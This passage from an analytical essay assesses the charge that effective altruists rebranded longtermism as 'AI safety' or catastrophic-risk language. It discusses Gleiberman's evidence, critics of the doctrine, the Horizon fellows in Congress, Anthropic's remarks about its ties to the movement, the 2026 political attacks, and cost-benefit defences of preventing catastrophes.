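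In a 2002 strategy document, James Hughes, who two decades later called the TESCREAL critique a conspiracy theory, urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. According to Gleiberman, Yudkowsky's campaign for "Friendly AI" became an effort to ensure "AI-safety" as part of the same shift.

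Gleiberman treats this mainly as repackaging, which understates what changed. Hughes was asking libertarians to accept regulation, which would have changed their politics. "Friendly AI" already meant an AI designed not to harm people. Gleiberman is more persuasive about the goal that stayed the same. Some readers of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* mistook him for an opponent of advanced AI, but he told an interviewer the next year that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

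Effective altruists were already debating whether to drop "longtermism" in early 2022, while FTX was still rich and admired. Scott Alexander pointed out that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", a prospect that alarms people without requiring them to accept any philosophy about the distant future. He preferred to talk about existential risk, but conceded that the two views rarely differ in practice. MacAskill replied that the movement should use both terms, depending on the audience.

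Gleiberman takes this to show that leaders use whatever message gets the results they want. Her reading leaves out a condition in the reply she quotes, where MacAskill recommends promoting "a diversity of memes that we believe". Choosing among true descriptions is milder than saying whatever works, though it can still mislead. The exchange also gives a motive for abandoning "longtermism" that had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried.

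### How far the quotations go

Gleiberman's findings, which the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt later popularised, depend heavily on which documents she chose to read closely. She gave priority to posts by leaders and other core members, and to posts about recruitment and how to talk about the movement, where anyone would find people discussing presentation. These posts are enough to show that influential members recommended keeping quiet about AI, but not how many took the advice. To find out, a researcher would have to gather all the posts on how to present the movement and count how many advised hiding AI, how many mentioning it, and how many leading with it, which Gleiberman does not report doing.

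Her work on funding has a similar gap. She documents grants to students and the purchase of a manor house outside Oxford for just under £15 million, but she doesn't compare the movement's total spending on poverty with its total spending on AI risk. The comparison matters because an organisation that talks to the public about malaria nets and spends nine-tenths of its money on them has described itself fairly, even if its founders privately consider AI more important.

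Part of her conclusion also follows from her definitions. She calls members who care mainly about poverty "grassroots effective altruists" and treats the leaders' version as the movement that actually exists. Poverty-focused members therefore can't count as evidence against her claim, however many there are. In 2011 Utilitymonster estimated that only 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's general members were heavily interested in existential risk.

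Public forums are also odd evidence for a hidden aim, since anyone with a search engine could read Utilitymonster's advice. From 2016, 80,000 Hours consistently put AI and existential risk at the top of its published list of the world's biggest problems. Gleiberman's own phrase for this is "hidden in plain sight".

People can still miss public information. Someone who gave to a malaria charity after reading MacAskill's newspaper columns had no reason to search a utilitarian forum. Gleiberman writes that even Peter Singer apparently took the younger philosophers' interest in AI for a thought experiment. Singer discussed existential risk at length in his 2015 book, but presented it as being at the edge of what the movement discussed. The malaria donor misunderstood the movement, but the money still bought malaria nets. A student who planned a career around how the movement presented itself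 publicly had more to lose from the same mistake.

One reply from inside the movement is that the ambiguity is inherent in the movement's central idea. "Do the most good you can with limited resources" doesn't specify a cause. People who assume that nobody can reliably influence the far future will conclude that they should support malaria nets or economic growth, while those who assume that we can influence it, and that it matters overwhelmingly, will conclude that they should work to prevent extinction. Any accurate definition of effective altruism has to allow both conclusions.

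This explains why the definition was vague but not Vollmer's fundraising, where someone who had already chosen one cause asked for money for another. The movement's own guidance had begun to address that problem well before FTX failed. A 2019 guide for local groups warned organisers that mentioning only poverty or animal welfare could be misleading, and recommended telling newcomers about AI too. Gleiberman cites this guide and agrees that leaders had become more open about AI from about 2016. She also writes that she has "no doubt" that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good.

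### What researchers mean by "safety"

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the people who work professionally on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper, which appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's, examines four of the community's activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

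They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and ends up building language models at a technology company. This is much like Gleiberman's funnel, except that nobody hides where the path leads, and the student meets the argument about superintelligence at the start.

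Ahmed and colleagues say that the Future Fund's grants strengthened this community and that it was "still going strong" after the fund dissolved. That supports the claim that people and ideas outlasted the scandal. But they treat "AI safety" as the name of the field and effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as its foundations, and they don't suggest that anyone adopted the name to conceal those foundations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths.

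Even researchers use "AI safety" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest definition, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, research on biased hiring software is safety research. Yet people in the field often define it by catastrophic risks. Wikipedia's article opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as "particularly concerned with existential risks". The researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in a 2022 overview, though he admitted that "AI safety" was vague enough to allow other readings.

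Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad definition. Bowman wrote his overview before FTX collapsed, so the phrase already had two meanings for anyone who took it up afterwards. Roytburg and Miller (2025) likewise find in *Mind the Gap!* that safety and ethics researchers share terms but differ in motive and scope.

Silva and Oduro (2026) compared published safety and ethics research in *Whose Safety?*. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, or from about 35 a year to about 1,290, and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

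Some of that contrast follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They assigned each one to a single category, defining ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on matters such as misalignment and catastrophic risk, so a paper about racist software would usually count as ethics. Their vocabulary count is better evidence. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety, so a voter who expects "AI safety research" to deal with discrimination will usually be disappointed. None of this can be tied to FTX in particular, since the boom in language models came in the same years.

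They also dispute the word "catastrophic". In their view, whoever defines catastrophe decides whose suffering counts as one and whose counts as mere "bias". They report that most AI companies' published safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. This is a serious objection to how the field uses the word, but it would apply even if no one had ever used the word "longtermism". People also described the danger from machines as a catastrophe long before the movement existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of the "catastrophe" of machines dominating people.

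### Critics who object to the doctrine

The philosopher Alice Crary, who wrote *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, objects to longtermism's moral theory, whatever its supporters call it. Longtermists add up wellbeing across places and centuries from what they call "the point of view of the universe". Crary argues that nobody can recognise injustice from that viewpoint, because understanding why a group is poor or why a flood hits it hardest requires knowing its history and who benefits from the present arrangements. She rejects Singer's proposal to keep effective altruism but drop the emphasis on extinction, because the method would stay the same.

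She is angriest about how longtermists treat disasters that would kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. She writes that they ask whether global heating will cause extinction or "only" kill billions, and that they rank it below AI because survivors could rebuild.

Her complaint suggests a way to test whether a move from "existential" to "catastrophic" risk is sincere. Compare a disaster that is certain to kill four billion people, after which humanity recovers, with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. A longtermist who expects a trillion future people will put the AI risk first, while someone who counts only people alive today will consider the other disaster fifty times worse. An organisation that really does now care about catastrophes in general should give much more weight than before to those humanity would survive. If it still works only on extinction threats, it needs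 another explanation, such as a belief that AI is very likely to kill everyone soon.

Crary also co-edited a book of essays against effective altruism. Chappell (2023), in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, compared the book's contributors to the candlemakers in an old satire who petition against competition from the sun. He meant that any improvement gives somebody grounds to complain. The comparison may suit activists who resent losing donations to malaria charities, but it doesn't answer Crary's objection to ranking billions of deaths below a small chance of extinction.

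AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, took a more conciliatory position in September 2025. In its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and say they take long-term risks from AI seriously. They name longtermism and effective altruism as their targets and quote MacAskill's recent work. They don't accuse anyone of disguising those views, which they evidently recognised despite three years of changing vocabulary.

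Loi and colleagues object that longtermists treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable, so that the public debates how to control it instead of whether to build it. They also distrust the arithmetic that lets a small chance of extinction outweigh any present violation of human rights, since the probability comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened. That is a good point, and it applies equally to people who fear AI only for the sake of those now alive. Finally, they suspect that the method favours dangers with simple causes. Human rights abuses might weaken democracy, leave governments unable to cooperate, and so expose humanity to a threat it could otherwise have met. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as a runaway AI, and that longtermists give it far less attention.

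Loi and colleagues also worry that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from January 2025, questions whether it does. It attributes the prominence of technology executives in the debate to the power and money they already had, and argues that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now. AlgorithmWatch's best evidence of influence is that a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the movement had access to him, but not that he neglected discrimination or surveillance as a result.

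## Journalists and political opponents

In October 2023 the political news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two years later, AlgorithmWatch cited this arrangement, which had put an adviser in Senator Heinrich's office. Politico's story gave people who had never heard of Bostrom a reason to care, because it was about who was advising Congress, while Torres, Gebru and Gleiberman had written about what effective altruists believed and how they talked.

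### Fellows in Congress

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for readers of Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI.

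The fellows came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government or at think tanks. Most had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such staff. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

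Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly", which isn't quite right, because Horizon had announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the notice in its own version of the story. Politico wrote that the fellows' network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's "long-term risks", and that critics feared this would divert Congress from more immediate rules for tech firms. The placements and funding are documented, but it is harder to establish what the fellows did once they arrived or what advice anyone gave.

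Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench existing monopolies. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeated her remarks, along with a denial by Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, that the foundation had any say in choosing or placing the fellows. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden only the rich companies that build them, and so would help smaller firms. He and Raji could both be right, because a start-up below the rules' threshold would pay nothing, but one that grew large enough to challenge OpenAI would cross it and face costs OpenAI had already absorbed.

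In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, commenters disagreed about how fair Politico had been. One thought it "very reasonable" to raise the conflict of interest created by Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties to AI companies. Others complained that Politico had let a computer scientist dismiss long-term risk as "Terminator, blah blah blah", and said a little reading would have turned up serious arguments. Another answered that effective altruists had written those arguments for one another, in jargon that assumed readers already accepted Bostrom's work. An organisation that acted on this criticism would have to use plainer language, and its opponents might then accuse it of hiding its old vocabulary.

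Politico's second story, in early 2024, reported that two nonprofits funded by tech billionaires, the Center for AI Policy and an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, had begun lobbying Washington to protect humanity from extinction. Schonauer (2024) noted in *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Are Ramping Up Their Efforts* that many critics considered this a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The opinion piece *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* ridiculed that theory, arguing that people who want artificial general intelligence quickly outspend the sceptics by at least 200 to one. The ratio is the writer's own. For scale, Lazzaro reports that five large tech companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

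Whatever their motives, the two nonprofits were warning legislators about extinction more than a year after FTX failed. If they had been trying to abandon the old vocabulary, they probably wouldn't have led with its most alarming word.

The political slant of the fellows' story changed as other outlets retold it. Critics such as Raji worried about monopoly, and others about harms that AI was already doing. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, said that a "left-wing" philanthropy was shaping AI policy, although two of the three senators working with Schumer were Republicans. In all these versions, the complaint was about money and affiliation rather than vocabulary.

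### Weiss-Blatt's "bait-and-switch"

In May 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a polemic in Techdirt based on Gleiberman's research. She argues that the movement used global poverty to draw people in and then switched to AI. She mentions Bankman-Fried mainly to remind readers where they have heard of the movement, and she doesn't argue that his fall changed its vocabulary.

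Weiss-Blatt makes a much stronger claim about motive than Gleiberman does. She concludes that the founders "planned – from day one – to mislead donors and new members". Most of her evidence consists of the forum posts that Gleiberman had already collected. These show influential people recommending discretion, but not the founders agreeing on a plan, and Gleiberman thought that everyone in the movement was sincere.

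Weiss-Blatt also reads more into two of the quotations than they support. In November 2012 MacAskill wrote on LessWrong that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", then work on existential risk dwarfs poverty relief. He added that saving a life in a poor country was still good. Weiss-Blatt first quotes the sentence with its condition, but she drops the "if" in her conclusion, which makes it read like a confession. MacAskill probably did take the arguments seriously, so the cut may not misstate his opinion, but it makes him sound far more dismissive of poverty than he was.

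The other quotation comes from Oliver Habryka, who helps decide which longtermist projects get grants. He wrote that his "primary reason" for not wanting the movement to work entirely on longtermism was that this would break "implicit promises" it had made to the outside world. Weiss-Blatt introduces this as a claim that the *only* reason to keep supporting other causes is to preserve the public's *perception* of the movement. Habryka may also have cared about reputation, but he was describing an obligation to people who had trusted the movement.

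She does add some telling material. In 2017 an anonymous former employee of an effective altruist organisation reported hearing people say, "wink, nod", that poverty was a way to attract recruits before converting them to AI or animal suffering. The report is hearsay, but the former employee had no obvious reason to invent it and found the practice disturbing. In 2016, six years before FTX collapsed, Rob Bensinger, who managed communications at Yudkowsky's institute, was already thinking about which dangers sounded respectable. He doubted that malaria nets should be the movement's public face, and wrote that if appearances were the main concern, effective altruists would talk more about subjects between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity.

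Weiss-Blatt calls the talk of giving to the poor a "mirage". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in 2026 that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, most of the movement's money went to the kind of cause it advertised.

### From extinction to national security

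Weiss-Blatt also objected to the way AI safety groups test their slogans. They study how people of different parties, ages and levels of education respond to warnings of extinction and calls for a moratorium. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an opinion piece published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits her newsletter with drawing attention to a large British study, which found that the message that AI will cause human extinction had largely failed. Its writer respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction but distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI.

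This charge is also about changing words while keeping the aim, but the motive is persuasion and FTX isn't involved. Testing a message also doesn't make it dishonest to use. A campaigner who fears both extinction and the effect of chatbots on children can talk to parents about children without pretending, even after learning that parents respond to that concern. It would be different if the campaigner didn't care about children's safety and would drop the issue once a law passed.

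In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate powerful AI models that the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. One opponent argued in a newsletter that the bill's supporters changed their case as they met resistance. The opponent said they had started from the science-fiction reasoning of effective altruism, then borrowed older arguments about terrorism, social media and partisan politics, and eventually presented a bill about slowing down AI research as a bill about bioterrorism that had Anthropic's support. In Washington, effective altruists were likewise recasting the case for slowing AI in the language of national security. The writer concluded that "AI safety" had become deliberately vague.

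This accusation resembles the rebrand charge more closely than any other made by a political opponent in these years. It concerns a named group, a policy that stayed the same, and a change in the reasons its supporters gave. But the supposed cause was the need to win over sceptical legislators, and the new vocabulary had little to do with "longtermism" or Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists who talked about engineered pathogens in 2024 were emphasising an existing worry, since the Future Fund had listed "catastrophic biorisk" among its interests in February 2022.

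The newsletter's one good piece of evidence came from the other side. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had complained that many people at other organisations agreed with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version". The institute gave no names in that remark and had its own reasons to want allies to be blunter, but it knew these people far better than the bill's opponents did.

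National-security language also attracts people with no connection to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, observed that effective altruists and security hawks both tend to favour export controls to limit China's military use of AI. Its article was critical of Horizon but treated this as a real overlap in policy. Hawks who support the controls get the policy they want, even if their colleagues support it because they fear extinction.

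### Anthropic and the label "effective altruism"

The best-documented case of evasion in these years concerns Anthropic. Wired asked the company's leaders about effective altruism for an article published in March 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

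On 30 March a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum objected. burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, borrowed the title from OpenAI's board, which had accused its chief executive of the same failing. The post set the two answers beside a list of ties, among them:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, while working as a technical adviser to it.
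- Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025.
- Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge and was once married to MacAskill.
- Three people then sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. One was Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded. The third, Kanika Bahl, ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported.
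- Three of the movement's biggest funders were early investors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

burner2 thought it "perfectly fine" for the Amodeis not to call themselves effective altruists, but dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. They could simply have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by its principles.

The comments were sharper. One reader, Nick Laing, found the 2017 web page for Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding, which described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism" and asked for donations to charities that GiveWell recommended. Laing wrote that it was hard to see Amodei's claim not to be an expert as anything but a lie. A commenter named Buck replied that marrying an expert doesn't make you one. That is true, but the page suggests that Amodei was enthusiastic herself. Others thought it unfair to quote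 someone's wedding page at all. They had a point about manners, but Amodei's view of the movement was a matter of public interest once she was running one of the world's leading AI companies.

Lorenzo Buonanno made the fullest defence. He pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that the movement had changed a great deal since. He argued that if a Catholic founded a company with Catholic investors and later left the Church, it would not be dishonest to say that it wasn't a Catholic company, although some of its employees were Catholic. burner2 answered that a literally true statement can still mislead, and that someone who read only Askell's remark might imagine a firm like Google, where you occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

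The evidence here for the rebrand charge's four claims is uneven. The vocabulary did change between 2017, when the couple's wedding page welcomed effective altruism by name, and 2025, when Amodei called the term outdated. But the page was written for wedding guests and the later remark was made to a technology magazine, and people often talk differently to their friends and to the press. A published interview from before 2022 would make a fairer comparison.

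Nobody at Anthropic has said that reputation was the reason. burner2 inferred it from effective altruism's bad associations in some circles. The inference is plausible, since a company that took Bankman-Fried's money had more reason than most to avoid the subject. Neel Nanda, another commenter, agreed that many people in AI had a poor opinion of the movement, and thought some of them wrongly blamed it for the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman. That would give Anthropic a commercial reason, unrelated to FTX, to avoid being associated with the movement.

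The continuity of people and money is well documented, with some exceptions. Buonanno objected that Bahl had worked in global health before effective altruism existed, and that taking a grant from a movement doesn't make you a member. After looking further, he conceded that the link was stronger than he had thought, because Open Philanthropy had been her charity's main funder for years. Beliefs are harder to establish. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist wrote that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm, but vastly less so than organisations that really belong to the movement. The employee found the quotations misleading when read alone, but also thought it hard to look good when a journalist is looking for your most damning remarks.

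The case is weakest on whether anyone was misled. Wired printed Amodei's answer next to the facts about her husband, and Askell's next to the fact that MacAskill was her former husband, so readers learned about the ties in the same paragraph as the attempt to play them down. The statements could have misled someone who saw them elsewhere, such as a legislator who read them in a briefing and concluded that Anthropic's policy proposals owed nothing to the movement. burner2 gives no example of this.

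It is also unclear how much a few sentences can show. A commenter called Yarrow noted that the post's title implies a pattern of evasion, while its evidence comes from a single article. Askell made a similar complaint in January 2026, writing that what she had said was true and had been part of "a much longer explanation that was better". Amodei has since given another interviewer a fuller answer, comparing herself to someone who shares some of an ideology's ideas without joining the party. That answer is compatible with everything on burner2's list, unlike the remark about an outdated term.

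This all concerns the name "effective altruism". Neither woman was choosing between "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", and the post doesn't accuse them of it. The case is good evidence that people with ties to effective altruism sometimes became evasive about the label after FTX, but it can't show that anyone changed how they described the danger.

By February 2026 critics were describing the same ties as a secret. Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, an article for the online magazine Spiked, that a newspaper profile of Askell had revealed the movement's influence, which was "previously kept well hidden". But burner2 had posted the list on a public forum almost a year earlier, and Wired had printed part of it before that.

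### The attacks of 2026

Senior members of the Trump administration began targeting effective altruism in mid-September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. One image showed Trump with a raised fist above the Pentagon and a caption promising that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". In *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) traced the hostility back through the beliefs that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL.

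Officials made similar criticisms. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called their ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. They too are inferring motive, though their interpretation fits the administration's open opposition to regulation.

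They also cite a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This undermines the idea that fear of extinction is effective altruism in disguise, because the movement is so small that very few of those respondents can be hiding a belief in longtermism.

Other opponents focused on Anthropic. Strom (2026) used the FTX investment against the company in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

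In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Anthropic's support for regulation was already public. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and backed a California law that makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols. Amodei replied that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". Sacks later argued that organisations tied to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. Anthropic openly supported regulation both times, but the hidden motive Sacks alleged had changed from progressive politics to a fear of doom.

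The movement's leaders responded by talking more about effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report that the South African broadcaster published on 9 November, quotes Robinson as saying that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, though AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. AFP does not mention that Robinson had been one of Anthropic's trustees, which is relevant to an article about the movement's ties to AI companies.

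AFP also reports that the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and that a White House memo accused it of preferring "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do care about the suffering of shrimp and have long said so in public, so the memo could mock the belief without accusing them of disguising it.

### The same ties, opposite complaints

On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Sacks thinks effective altruists want to restrict the industry. Both can point to the same billionaires and company, but they draw opposite conclusions about what the money was for.

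Some campaigners for AI safety now agree with part of the left-wing complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future. The worry has a financial basis. In April 2025 Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on burner2's post, guessed that Anthropic shares held by people sympathetic to effective altruism might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. A commenter named Jason pointed out that if a movement hopes to receive that money, outsiders have reason to discount what it says about Anthropic, and the movement has the burden of showing that its policy advice is unbiased.

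But affiliation is a poor guide to what a person wants. The Anthropic employee who defended the company in the same discussion noted that much of the strongest opposition to it also came from people associated with effective altruism. Someone who signed a giving pledge in 2012 may now work at Anthropic or protest outside it.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 portrayed the Center for AI Safety as an arm of effective altruism, citing nearly $10 million in funding from Open Philanthropy. Its leader, Dan Hendrycks, has since voiced a similar suspicion about the AI industry. In another AI Frontiers article, *Suicidal Compassion*, he argues that utilitarians at AI companies hope for a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

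Torres had said something similar about Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn against building superintelligence. Hendrycks makes the accusation against people inside AI companies. In both cases, the accuser has to show what someone hopes AI will become, which a grant record or a shareholding can't prove.

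## The defence, and insiders who concede part of the charge

The defence of the new vocabulary starts with the point that an AI catastrophe would kill people who are already alive. If someone mainly wants to protect those people, "catastrophic risk" describes their concern better than "longtermism" did.

### A case that leaves out future people

Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the method American agencies use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, 500 times the threshold in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the chance of one within a century is at least 17%, or about 1.85% within a decade. Five billion is more than five-ninths of the world's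 population, so an American's chance of dying this way in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of precautions, mostly against pandemics, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the decade's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, so the benefit comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of this, or $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting people born later.

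AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. At the same rates, that money would be well spent if it lowered the probability of catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000.

The inputs are open to dispute, since Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement and the tenth of a percentage point is Shulman and Thornley's own figure. But a sceptic can dispute them by arguing about how dangerous AI is and what would help, without debating population ethics. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, written seven months before FTX fell, Scott Alexander saw this as an advantage of saying "existential risk".

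The argument is weaker when the audience is a donor. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life on the roads should find catastrophe prevention cheap, but a donor can compare it with malaria nets. In autumn 2025 a forum post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, repeated the claim that nobody needs longtermism to make existential risk a top priority, and Thornley objected in the comments. On the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, reducing the risk saves the life of someone now alive for about $9,000, which would save about two people if spent on malaria prevention.

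Another commenter replied that if a $26 billion "Manhattan project" for AI safety cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save lives at $325 each. The two estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much risk the money would remove. By Thornley's figures, the project would match the cost of saving a life from malaria if it cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. There is little evidence on whether the real reduction would be larger or smaller.

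A legislator can therefore take the new wording at face value more safely than a donor can. If a fundraiser privately agreed with Thornley about the price but told donors that preventing catastrophes is the best way to help people now alive, the donors would be misled, even though "catastrophic" accurately describes the danger.

### People who came by another route

Claire Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded recruitment for longtermist work. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), she observed that many people working on existential risk had become effective altruists first and longtermists second, and so tended to lead newcomers along the same path. She thought most newcomers no longer needed to follow that path, because if a few people are doing reckless things with technology that might soon kill you and your family, that is reason enough to want them stopped. She also found the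 word "longtermism" misleading because it suggests sustainability and distant concerns, while she was worried about technology that might arrive soon.

One of Zabel's reasons was honesty. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general when recruiters wanted and expected them to end up somewhere more specific. Gleiberman had made much the same complaint about the movement's recruitment funnel, which it was Zabel's job to fund.

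She acknowledged a weakness in her proposal. She knew of relatively few people who had taken up full-time work on AI or biosecurity because of existential risk alone, although she thought this was less true in 2023 than when she first drafted the argument. Such people did exist, including a full-time safety researcher who wrote in early 2022 that they prioritised people now alive and did not really identify as a longtermist.

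According to Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, such people had become common by October 2026. AI safety now has its own courses and fellowships, many people join because they care about AI, and in practice it is becoming a separate movement. Most of the safety people Olvera knows work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Many of them would rather not be called "AI safety" either, though critics regard that as the clean label. Olvera was defending the movement against the Trump administration's attacks, and the evidence for the trend is a description of acquaintances, without numbers.

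AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they had expected more than 40% to agree. The respondents were volunteers from online forums, and someone can accept longtermism while wanting the movement to do other things as well. The result also doesn't show what alignment researchers think of longtermism. Still, it makes it unsafe to assume that any effective altruist who talks about AI is privately a longtermist.

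The survey also gives critics some support. AE Studio noticed that the movement's funding matched members' mistaken beliefs about what other members wanted more closely than it matched what members actually wanted. This is probably because large funders care more about existential risk than members do. If so, a typical member's doubts about longtermism are weak evidence about the views of the people who choose which organisations get money, and perhaps what those organisations call themselves.

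### What a coalition can ask for

"Longtermism" is a bad name for what a coalition shares if some of its members are longtermists and others are parents worried about their children. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about democracies. A government guided by strong longtermism would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for small reductions in the risk of extinction. It might build underground colonies whose permanently isolated residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would throw that government out, so longtermists who want governments to prevent catastrophes need an argument that other people can accept.

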